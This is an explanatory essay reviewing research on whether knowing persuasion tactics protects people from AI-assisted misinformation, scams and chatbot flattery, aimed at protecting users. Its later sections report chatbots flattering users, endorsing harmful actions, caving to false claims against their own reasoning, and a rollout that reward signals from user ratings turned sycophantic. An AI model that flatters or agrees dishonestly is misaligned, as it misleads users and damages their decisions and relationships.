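*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar drawback in a study of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The researchers tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, so their results apply to inoculation only by analogy. Almost all of these measures reduced belief in false claims, but in the United States and Poland they also reduced belief in true ones. Versions redesigned to avoid this did no better. In a second survey of the American participants a week later, both effects had disappeared.

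Supporters of inoculation have replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford calls this a clear signal but not a decisive one, and points out that all the data came from the researchers' own group. If the group's false headlines were unrealistically easy to identify, for example, adding more of its studies would not fix that.

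The criticism also has a weakness. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that some of the extra suspicion may come from how researchers design their tests. People who see mostly false headlines may reasonably start to doubt the true ones too.

The videos probably teach a little real discrimination, since their trials compared manipulative posts with closely matched neutral ones. The case for the games is weaker, although better teaching may help. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises that told players whether their answers were right. In one trial with 2,558 people, discrimination improved by 0.06 with the exercises and not at all with the game alone. The gain was tiny,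 but players who did the exercises also became less suspicious of everything than those who had only the game (0.16 against 0.35).

### Warning people about chatbots

The trials with chatbots have mostly tested parts of inoculation, especially the warning. In the preprint *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Only some of them first read a short warning that language models can sound confident while being wrong, may have been prompted to persuade, and may present only one side.

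The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 37 to 59 percent. This was a reduction of only about two points on a hundred-point scale, because the views had not moved far to begin with. Also telling some participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference. Trust in AI in general did not fall significantly.

This is the best evidence so far that a brief lesson can reduce persuasion by a chatbot. But the participants read the warning just before the conversation, and a real manipulator wouldn't provide one. People would have to remember a warning they read a month earlier at the right moment, and the booster trials suggest that they often wouldn't. The experiment also didn't test whether the warning made people more likely to reject good arguments from a chatbot.

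DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) give a reason to worry that warnings can also make people resist accurate information. In their experiment, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party made the chatbot 28 percent less persuasive. Since the chatbot was correcting errors, the message helped people keep their mistaken beliefs. A politician who wants supporters to ignore accurate corrections could use this kind of warning.

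A more elaborate lesson had a similar problem. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model in training. Afterwards AI persuaded them less often in both ethical and unethical scenarios. They still viewed ethical recommendations more favourably than unethical ones, so they had not entirely lost the ability to tell them apart.

Telling people only that a message came from AI seems to do much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and the third nothing about the author. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a hundred-point scale.

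Nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label, but it made no significant difference to support. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The experiment took place in July 2024 and used factual messages, which may seem equally credible whoever wrote them. A label might matter more for a personal story or an emotional appeal.

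Other studies have found that people judge arguments to be less persuasive when they are labelled as written by AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one such experiment. But people's opinion of an argument is a poor guide to whether it changes their minds, so the two results may not conflict.

A label identifies the author but not the motive. Orchinik and Rand's participants all knew they were talking to a machine, and learning that it might be trying to persuade them helped some of them. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, in which suspecting a motive makes people use their defences.

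### Why people don't argue with a machine

Knowing that the speaker is a machine may even make a conversation more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against whatever the person had said first. People who believed they were talking to AI argued back less, and the model persuaded them more.

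The explanation seems to be how people think of chatbots. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had a fixed position. People may argue with a friend who says something wrong because they hope to change the friend's mind. If they don't think a chatbot's mind can be changed, they have less reason to argue, so they leave its arguments unanswered.

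Inoculation works largely by helping people counterargue, so it may not help someone who thinks arguing with software is pointless. They may remember the lesson and have a good rebuttal ready, but never use it. This could also explain why labels had no effect in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, where participants read a fixed message and had no chance to win over its author, human or not. People in a live conversation do have that chance, so a notice saying "you are talking to an AI" might weaken their resistance by making the attempt seem pointless. That is an inference from two quite different experiments, and it doesn't justify dropping such notices, since people have other good reasons to want to know what they are talking to.

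Tomaino's topics were also very mild. People may argue much harder with a chatbot that tries to get their savings than with one that argues for evening exercise. But people who have learned to rebut fixed messages may be unprepared for a chatbot that adapts to what they say.

Practising against a machine might help people resist manipulation. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* describes MindFort, a system in which people prepared for misinformation by reading, writing or debating with a chatbot, and reports that debating worked better than reading. The debates gave people a reason to argue with a machine and some experience of it answering back. It is still unknown whether that experience would help against a chatbot that was trying to cheat them.

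## Does scam awareness still work when AI writes the scam?

Most adults have been taught something about scams, perhaps by a bank leaflet, a yearly course at work or a worried relative. These lessons usually cover two kinds of warning sign. *Surface signs* are faults in how a message looks or sounds, such as bad spelling, a greeting to "Dear customer", or a voice that doesn't suit the supposed caller. *Structural signs* come from what a scammer needs the victim to do, such as hurry, keep a secret, or pay in an unusual way.

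A scam can usually work without surface signs such as spelling mistakes, which rarely help the swindler and which a language model can easily remove. Signs that come from how the scam works are harder to remove because, however polished the message is, the money still has to reach the thief before anyone stops it.

### The bank call without its mistakes

Suppose the man who phones the retired teacher about her savings also asks her not to tell her bank branch about the call. The table lists the signs that might warn her and how AI is likely to change each one.

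| Sign in the call | Kind | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy phrases, or an accent that doesn't fit the story | Surface | Removes it |
| The caller knows nothing about her | Surface | Removes it if the facts are online |
| The caller stumbles when she asks something unexpected | Surface | Mostly removes it |
| She has only a few minutes to act | Structural | May weaken it |
| She must not tell the branch | Structural | Makes the excuse more convincing |
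| She must not ring the bank herself | Structural | Leaves it in place |
| She must move her savings to an account she has never used | Structural | Leaves it in place |

Urgency is probably the least durable of the structural signs. Fraudsters hurry people partly because a victim with an evening to think may phone her daughter, and partly because their own time costs money. Software can wait at little expense, and if it spends three weeks winning the teacher's trust, she may no longer want to phone her daughter. The request for a transfer is a more durable sign, because the fraud can't work without it.

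### What training achieved before AI wrote the emails

The best evidence on scam awareness comes from studies of phishing, in which criminals pose as a trusted sender to get someone to click a link, open a file or type in a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In laboratory studies, people usually identify phishing better after training, though in some studies the gain disappeared within one to five months.

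*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a much harder test at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. The study followed 19,789 employees through eight monthly rounds of fake emails in 2023. The centre assigned staff at random to five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, people who clicked a link saw only an error page. In the other four, they saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and the lesson was either general or about the email that had just fooled them.

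On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The story in the email affected clicking far more, as four of the ten emails show.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, trained groups (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
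| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Over the eight months, 56 percent of the staff clicked at least once. Avoiding one email was a poor sign that someone would avoid the next.

Most people learned little because they hardly saw the lessons. In a typical round, only about 10 percent of staff clicked and reached the training page. More than half of the visits to that page ended within ten seconds, and people finished the lesson in less than a quarter of them. Those who completed interactive exercises were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues caution that people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway. People who completed more of the static lessons clicked more often.

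All staff also had to take a yearly online security course. How recently they had taken it made no significant difference to how often they clicked. People who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue.

The trial measures what extra lessons add for people who already know the basics, because the control group also had to take the yearly course and about 84 percent of staff were up to date with it. It therefore doesn't show that knowing about phishing is useless. A click also doesn't necessarily lead to a loss, since someone may follow a link and then leave when the page asks for a password.

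Other field trials have been no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees in which people who received training clicked more often than those who received none. A smaller follow-up by the same team found an improvement, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well. Staff may already know what to look for and need reminding to look. In the booster trials with videos, by contrast, a reminder of the danger alone did little, though those viewers had no employer checking on them.

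If people hardly use surface signs to spot scams, they lose little protection when AI removes those signs. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 26 warning cues of five types in simulated phishing emails sent to more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7.22 percent clicked and 16.81 percent reported the email. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey suggest that the type of cue made no difference to clicking.

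People seem to use surface signs when asked to judge an email. Help Net Security's *Public Instagram posts provide raw material for AI phishing campaigns* (2026) describes an experiment in which 70 people reviewed AI-written phishing emails alongside real phishing emails from a cybercrime database. They found the AI-written emails harder to identify as phishing, and rated some as less suspicious than legitimate emails. The real phishing emails often had less natural language and fewer personal details. As with the inoculation videos, spotting a fault when asked to is easier than noticing it in a full inbox.

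### How AI-written scams compare with human ones

*Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports the Brigham Young University experiment behind many recent headlines. The researchers recruited 25 people who had shared details about their jobs, hobbies and social media posts. GPT-4 and a group of students who had studied phishing then wrote text messages to them from the same instructions. Each participant ranked twelve printed messages, six from each source, by how likely they would be to click, and marked the point where they would stop clicking.

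Participants said they would click on 28 percent of the AI's messages and 21 percent of the students'. In a sample this small, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The odds of a click could have been anywhere from 15 percent lower to 145 percent higher for an AI message than for a student's.

The preprint's analysis put the probability that the AI's messages were better by any margin at 80 percent, and the probability that they raised the odds of a click by more than half at only 20 percent. KSL, a Utah news outlet, reported that AI matched or outperformed humans in 80 percent of cases, which is a different quantity.

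The topic of a message had a clearer effect on whether people would click than who wrote it. Participants would have clicked on 38 percent of messages about their jobs, compared with 19 percent about hobbies and 17 percent about their own posts. According to KSL, people were also 2.3 times as likely to click on a message that mentioned a coworker as on one from a generic organisation.

Participants correctly guessed whether a human or the AI had written a message 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Outside a laboratory, people may not try to guess. Samoa News' *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was written by AI* describes two experiments in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-written messages, such as an emailed apology. Those who knew nothing about the author thought as well of the sender as those who believed a person had written the message.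 Even people who often used AI weren't noticeably more suspicious.

Even if people were good at telling whether AI wrote a message, this would be a weak defence against scams, because honest companies use AI to write to their customers and many criminals still write their own messages.

The Utah participants' comments about their choices are more useful than the click rates. GPT-4 put emojis in 66 percent of its messages and the students in 2 percent, and six participants said that emojis made a message less believable. So AI can add surface signs as well as remove them. But these signs were hard to interpret. When guessing who wrote a message, two participants took emojis as evidence of AI and three took them as evidence of a human. Such patterns also change from one model to the next, so a lesson about them would soon be out of date.

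Some participants relied on things they knew and the writer didn't. One noticed that a message mentioned a colleague called Mike, when nobody by that name worked there. Others said their employer never sends texts about security. These checks don't depend on the quality of the writing. Better information about the target could prevent the mistake about Mike, but to pass the second check, the writer would have to find out how the employer contacts its staff and use the same channel.

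Eight people mentioned urgency. Six said it made them less likely to click, and the other two said it would make them click because they would want to fix the problem quickly. But the six said this while sitting with a researcher, under no real pressure.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026; results first released in 2024) measured real clicks on emails sent to 101 people in four groups. The click rate was 12 percent for the control emails, 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated ones, and 56 percent when a human helped the AI. With only about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed quite a large difference between the AI and the experts, but it does show that both did much better than the control emails. In an earlier experiment by Heiding and others, GPT-4 working alone had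 done worse than people trained in persuasive techniques.

In the largest comparison, personal phishing emails written by a human got more clicks than those written by AI. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) covered about 7,700 university employees who received simulated phishing emails as part of awareness training. AI systems searched the web for information about 3,310 of them and wrote each one a personal email, for about three cents each. About 10 percent clicked, compared with 3.9 percent for general emails. When an experienced researcher spent seven minutes writing each personal email, 24.2 percent clicked, though only 100 people received one.

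The AI's emails were less than half as effective as the researcher's but produced 330 clicks, compared with 24. Czybik and colleagues expect that more capable models may do better.

General emails written by people and by a model did about equally well, at 4.1 and 3.7 percent respectively. Better prose alone doesn't seem to help a phishing email much, at least when the human version is already competent. The advantage of personal emails may be smaller than it looks, because most of the general emails went to staff with no public information online, who may differ from other staff in other ways.

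A scammer has more chances to persuade someone in a conversation than in a single email. In a simulated romance scam, chatbots persuaded 46 percent of people to install a suspicious app, while human scammers persuaded 18 percent (Gaetano, 2026, *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*). Participants also trusted the chatbot more (Prada, 2026, *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*).

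| Experiment | AI succeeded | Humans succeeded | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francia and colleagues | 28% | 21% | Saying they would click |
| Heiding and colleagues | 54% | 54% | Clicking |
| Czybik and colleagues, personal emails | 10% | 24% | Clicking |
| Romance scam reported by Gaetano | 46% | 18% | Installing an app |

The ranking depends heavily on which humans the AI is compared with. The Utah students had fifteen minutes to write up to four messages, while the researcher in Czybik and colleagues' study was a specialist in phishing. AI costs far less than a skilled person, and the experiments show that it can fool many people, but they don't establish that it is better at scamming them.

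The romance scam is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on structural signs. A request from a stranger met online to install an unfamiliar app is a classic warning sign, yet nearly half of the people who talked to the chatbot installed the app. The request was as suspicious as it would have been on the first day, but by then they trusted the sender. Installing an app in a study is still a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

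### When the voice is familiar

A familiar voice used to be good evidence of who was calling. Fraudsters have long phoned grandparents pretending to be a grandchild in trouble, but they had to blame the strange voice on a cold or a bad line. Voice cloning software, which imitates a particular person's speech from a recording, can make that excuse unnecessary. AARP, an American organisation for older people, lists "family in distress" calls with cloned voices among the AI scams in the FBI's figures.

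Voice cloning matters less in the call from the bank, because the teacher has never met anyone in its fraud department. It would matter much more if the caller sounded like her daughter, because she would have more reason to stay on the line than with a stranger. Her daughter's voice would also make urgency and secrecy seem more natural, since someone who has just had an accident may well be frightened and embarrassed. The request to send money to an account neither of them has used before would still be suspicious.

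### What the loss figures can and can't show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims of online crime. Reported losses rose 26 percent in 2025 to $20.877 billion, including $17.7 billion from fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). They had risen 33 percent the year before, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025).

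The FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the total as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all losses. The table combines IC3's losses by type of crime with the AI-related losses reported by iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026).

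| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses linked to AI | AI's reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | Just over $30 million | 1% |
| Romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as a manager or supplier to get a company to pay them. The scam relies on convincing emails, so AI should be particularly useful for it, yet AI's reported share is the lowest of the three. The most likely explanation is that victims don't notice the AI. Someone who paid after watching a video of a celebrity may later realise that the video was fake, but a well-written email leaves no such clue, so victims wouldn't know to report that AI was used. The FBI says that AI's share may be understated.

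The count could also be too high, because a victim might mention AI when the fraud promised profits from an "AI trading system", even if people wrote every message. Both errors are hard to measure, so the $893 million is better read as the amount lost in cases where someone connected the fraud with AI.

The rise in total losses doesn't show that people have become easier to fool, either. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up 17 percent from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. But people don't report scam calls they ignored without noticing, so the figures don't measure what proportion of attempts succeed. Reported losses could rise because criminals make more attempts or take more from each victim, or because victims are more willing to report. Most reported losses have no known link to AI, and would be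 a serious problem without it.

People often pay despite a structural sign of fraud. Many consumer warnings say that a demand for cryptocurrency is such a sign, yet complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.3 billion, more than half of all losses, according to CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026). Losses through cryptocurrency cash machines rose from $246 million to $389 million in a year. In an investment scam, the victim may think she is buying cryptocurrency, so paying with it seems normal.

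### Which lessons are still worth teaching

Advice to look for bad spelling, clumsy greetings or a strange voice may now do harm. Mistakes are still a good reason to distrust a message, but people who learn that scams contain mistakes may trust a message that has none. Someone who expects fraudsters to sound foreign or confused could take a calm, fluent caller for a real bank employee. Similarly, people taught to spot AI's writing style may trust a scam that doesn't have it.

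It still helps to know what a scammer has to ask for. In the release announcing its figures, which the Banner Press printed, the FBI told people to "Take a Beat" and resist pressure to act quickly. That is sound advice against a caller who sets a deadline, but it offers less protection from a chatbot that has sent friendly messages for a month without pressing for a quick decision.

It would also make more sense to teach people to stop whenever they are about to hand over money, a password or control of a device than to ask them to judge every message. An email about holiday policy may ask only for a click, as honest work emails do every day, so it can show no structural signs of a scam. Those signs appear at the next step, when a page asks for a password. This recommendation is an inference from how these frauds work, and the field trials give little reason to expect that even a better lesson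 would change behaviour much.

It helps the teacher to consider what she is about to do. Moving her savings to an account that a caller has given her is a reason to stop, however genuine he sounds. She can then follow her rule of ringing the bank herself, which the Utah researchers also recommend, according to KSL.

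## Does scepticism of flattery protect people from flattering chatbots?

The retired teacher's rule of ringing the bank herself works because a thief has to ask for money at some point. A chatbot can flatter her without asking for anything. Suppose she has quarrelled with her sister about who should look after their mother, and a chatbot tells her she was right. Her rule doesn't help here, because there is no request to check. The harm, if there is any, is that she never phones her sister to apologise.

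Almost everyone knows about flattery, so it is a good test of whether recognising a tactic helps people resist it. If familiarity with a tactic were enough to resist it, flattery ought to be one of the weakest tactics a model could learn from people.

### Praise that people knew was empty

In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave each of them supposedly sincere praise, praise they knew had nothing to do with their work, or generic comments. Compared with the people who received generic comments, those who knew their praise was unrelated to their work felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more. They responded much like the people who received supposedly sincere praise.

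The experiment shows that praise can work when people know it carries no information, though each group had only about 14 people. It doesn't show whether praise works when people also know there is a motive behind it, because flattery from a computer in the 1990s had no obvious motive.

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested the effect of flattery with a department store leaflet that complimented readers on their fashion sense. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that participants overwhelmingly saw the leaflet as flattery meant to sell clothes. Even so, people who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the store much more favourably than people who could take their time, according to HKUST (2010), the researchers' university in Hong Kong.

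In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that hadn't flattered them. The flattering store's coupon was chosen by 54 percent of those who decided straight after reading the leaflet and 80 percent of those who decided three days later.

Chan and Sengupta argue that flattery produces a quick good feeling, which people correct for when they think about it but don't erase. Later, the feeling remains but the correction is harder to recall. The evidence is somewhat indirect, since people may instead have forgotten why they distrusted the store. The stakes were also low, and one study had only 55 students, according to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*. But on either explanation, people recognised the flattery and it still affected their choices.

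The usual advice to wait before deciding helps against an invented deadline, but here a delay seems to have helped the flatterer. Someone who wants to wait might do better to write down why she was suspicious.

Chan and Sengupta found that people who wrote about a good quality of their own before reading the leaflet were not affected by the flattery, while people who wrote about something they wanted to change in themselves were affected more. Someone who asks a chatbot whether she behaved badly may well be closer to the second group.

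### Why knowing it's a machine doesn't settle the matter

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argue that people respond to computers socially without meaning to. In one of their experiments, people rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if they were being polite to it. The participants used computers every day, and all of them denied being polite. Reeves and Nass think that people can reason their way out of such responses, but that this takes effort and tends to fail when they are tired or busy.

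Experience with computers may not help much either. *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) describes an earlier study by the same researchers, in which flattery from a computer worked on experienced users but not on inexperienced ones. The experienced users were more inclined to believe that the computer told the truth. Most people in an informal survey had expected the opposite.

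*What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (Lee, 2010) provides the best evidence that scepticism protects people. In one experiment, participants liked a flattering computer more than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answer. The suspicion disappeared when participants had to do a second task at the same time.

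Lee's result fits Campbell and Kirmani's proposal that people need spare attention to use what they know about persuaders. It suggests that the teacher could discount a chatbot's compliments if she thought about them, but often won't if she is upset about her sister or doing something else while she types.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Current chatbots can please people by agreeing with them as well as by complimenting them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than humans did, on average.

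The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was at fault in every one of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of them. The models also took the writer's side in an average of 47 percent of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

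The percentages for the harmful actions and the general advice questions leave out answers that took no clear position, which were common. In the Reddit test, the human rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the vote went against the writer. A model that judged these conflicts by tossing a coin would therefore have scored about 50 percent, which would show poor judgement but not quite flattery.

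The human answers also came from strangers, who had no friendship to protect. The teacher's best friend might well take her side as often as a chatbot does, but the teacher knows her friend is loyal and can allow for her bias. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

Those experiments involved 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where they had behaved badly, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The table shows the difference in ratings, on a seven-point scale, between people who received endorsement and people who received criticism.

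| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with an AI or human label | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28, 21 and 10 percent respectively. In their letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of the people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

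Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and, in two experiments, were 13 percent more willing to come back with similar questions.

The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with criticism, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. They left out a neutral reply partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their conflict, in which case endorsement would have been good advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral chatbot that presents several points of view, and reports that a flattering chatbot can gradually make dealing with people seem like harder work.

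Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but endorsement influenced both groups about equally. People can therefore be sceptical of a chatbot and still be influenced by its endorsement. A warm, friendly tone made no significant difference to how right participants thought they were or how much they wanted to make amends.

That second result suggests that people may be watching for the wrong signs. Someone wary of flattery will probably notice gushing praise. But "Your reaction was understandable given what she said" doesn't sound like flattery, and may even sound like the balanced view the user was hoping for.

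### The flattery that people did catch

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the chatbot had begun to praise almost everything they said. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what changed in the update. The company trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,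 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked it, and OpenAI gave the trial more weight. It later called this the wrong decision.

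OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It began to reach users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and describes the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

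The case is partly reassuring because the public recognised an old tactic within days and a company as large as OpenAI reversed the change. But users had unusual advantages. The change was sudden, so they could compare the new ChatGPT with the one they had used the week before. It was also extreme, and hundreds of millions of people experienced it at once and could discuss it with each other. Someone who has used only the flattering version and discusses it with nobody has none of these advantages. The users in OpenAI's trial were closer to that position, and their feedback favoured the launch.

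A gradual change would probably be harder to notice. If each update made the answers only slightly more agreeable, users would have no clear before and after to compare, and they would be used to each version by the time the next one arrived.

### How much the models of 2026 flatter

Crude flattery seems to have become less common since then. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) describes an earlier comparison that scored overt praise in long simulated conversations. In ChatGPT, the average intensity of praise was 1.66 out of 3 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

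*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no sycophancy, or none, on short tests, such as whether a model takes back a correct answer when the user objects. The paper concludes that these tests have become too easy to be informative, and harder tests support this conclusion.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give in to a user, played by another model, who is sure of something false and keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and maintained this until the twelfth turn, when it agreed with the user. The researchers counted a model as having given in only if it stated the false claim as a general truth in its own words. They ran the same test with questions that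 presupposed a stereotype.

| Model | False fact, gave in within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8 percent of cases where the model didn't give the correct answer even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which may have affected its own score, although a human who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 88 of them. Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, though they might well argue that long about a divorce.

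Tang and colleagues could read some models' written reasoning. When those models gave in, their reasoning still contained the correct answer in 50 to 89 percent of the turns analysed. Emotional appeals were the tactic most often followed by a weaker answer. A user who argues until the chatbot agrees will probably think they have won the argument. Tomaino's participants thought AI was hard to persuade, and its agreement would seem significant to anyone who believes that.

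Klem and Peters looked at milder behaviour in ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They measured whether a model validated a user who was in the wrong, softened its criticism, or accepted a one-sided account. They also tested whether a model would side with both people in the same quarrel. In one example, a 15-year-old complains that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in a second conversation the mother describes the same evening. The model contradicts itself if it tells both of them they did nothing wrong.

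DeepSeek did this in 82.3 percent of the quarrels when researchers used the programming interface meant for developers, and in 43 percent when they used the ordinary chat app. Answering by coin toss would produce this result in about 25 percent. The test can't distinguish a tendency to please the user from a general tendency to avoid blaming anyone, but in either case the mother and son would each hear what they wanted to hear.

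The chat apps that the public uses were generally more sycophantic than the programming interfaces that researchers use, even when the underlying model was the same, though DeepSeek was an exception. The largest difference was an odds ratio of 7.56. At that ratio, a model that validated users in half of its answers through the programming interface would do so in about 88 percent of its answers in the app. Klem and Peters cite a review which found that 96 percent of 113 sycophancy studies mainly used programming interfaces, so published figures may understate the sycophancy most people encounter.

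### Whether anyone notices the milder kind

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) comes closest to testing this. 24 beginners worked on problem-solving tasks with a very sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Half said afterwards that they had noticed no difference. Some of those who noticed one attributed it to the task or to how they had worded their questions.

Yet when the researchers asked about chatbots in everyday life, 12 of the 24 described some that were too agreeable or changed their answers to match the user. They weren't necessarily the same 12 who missed the difference in the study. Still, it seems people can know that chatbots flatter and fail to notice when one is doing it. The study was small and the conversations were short. Over several months, people might notice the flattery more, or get used to it.

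Some people who notice a chatbot's flattery object to it, but others don't mind. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions about ChatGPT. In about 9 percent of them, users expressed serious concerns, for example that constant validation encourages bad decisions or gives people an excuse to cut off friends. Some complained that praise for every idea made the chatbot's feedback worthless. But others valued the validation, and one user credited it with improving her mental health. Not all of this is manipulation, since a lonely person may want encouragement and know that the chatbot is flattering her.

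### Why user feedback can reward unnoticed flattery

If a company trains a model on users' ratings, the people who fail to notice flattery and the people who enjoy it push the model in the same direction. Only people who notice it and object push back. Let *n* be the share of users who don't notice or don't mind a little more flattery, and *a* the amount by which it raises their chance of pressing thumbs-up. Let *m* be the share who object, and *b* the amount by which it lowers theirs. The average rating goes up whenever

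*n* × *a* > *m* × *b*

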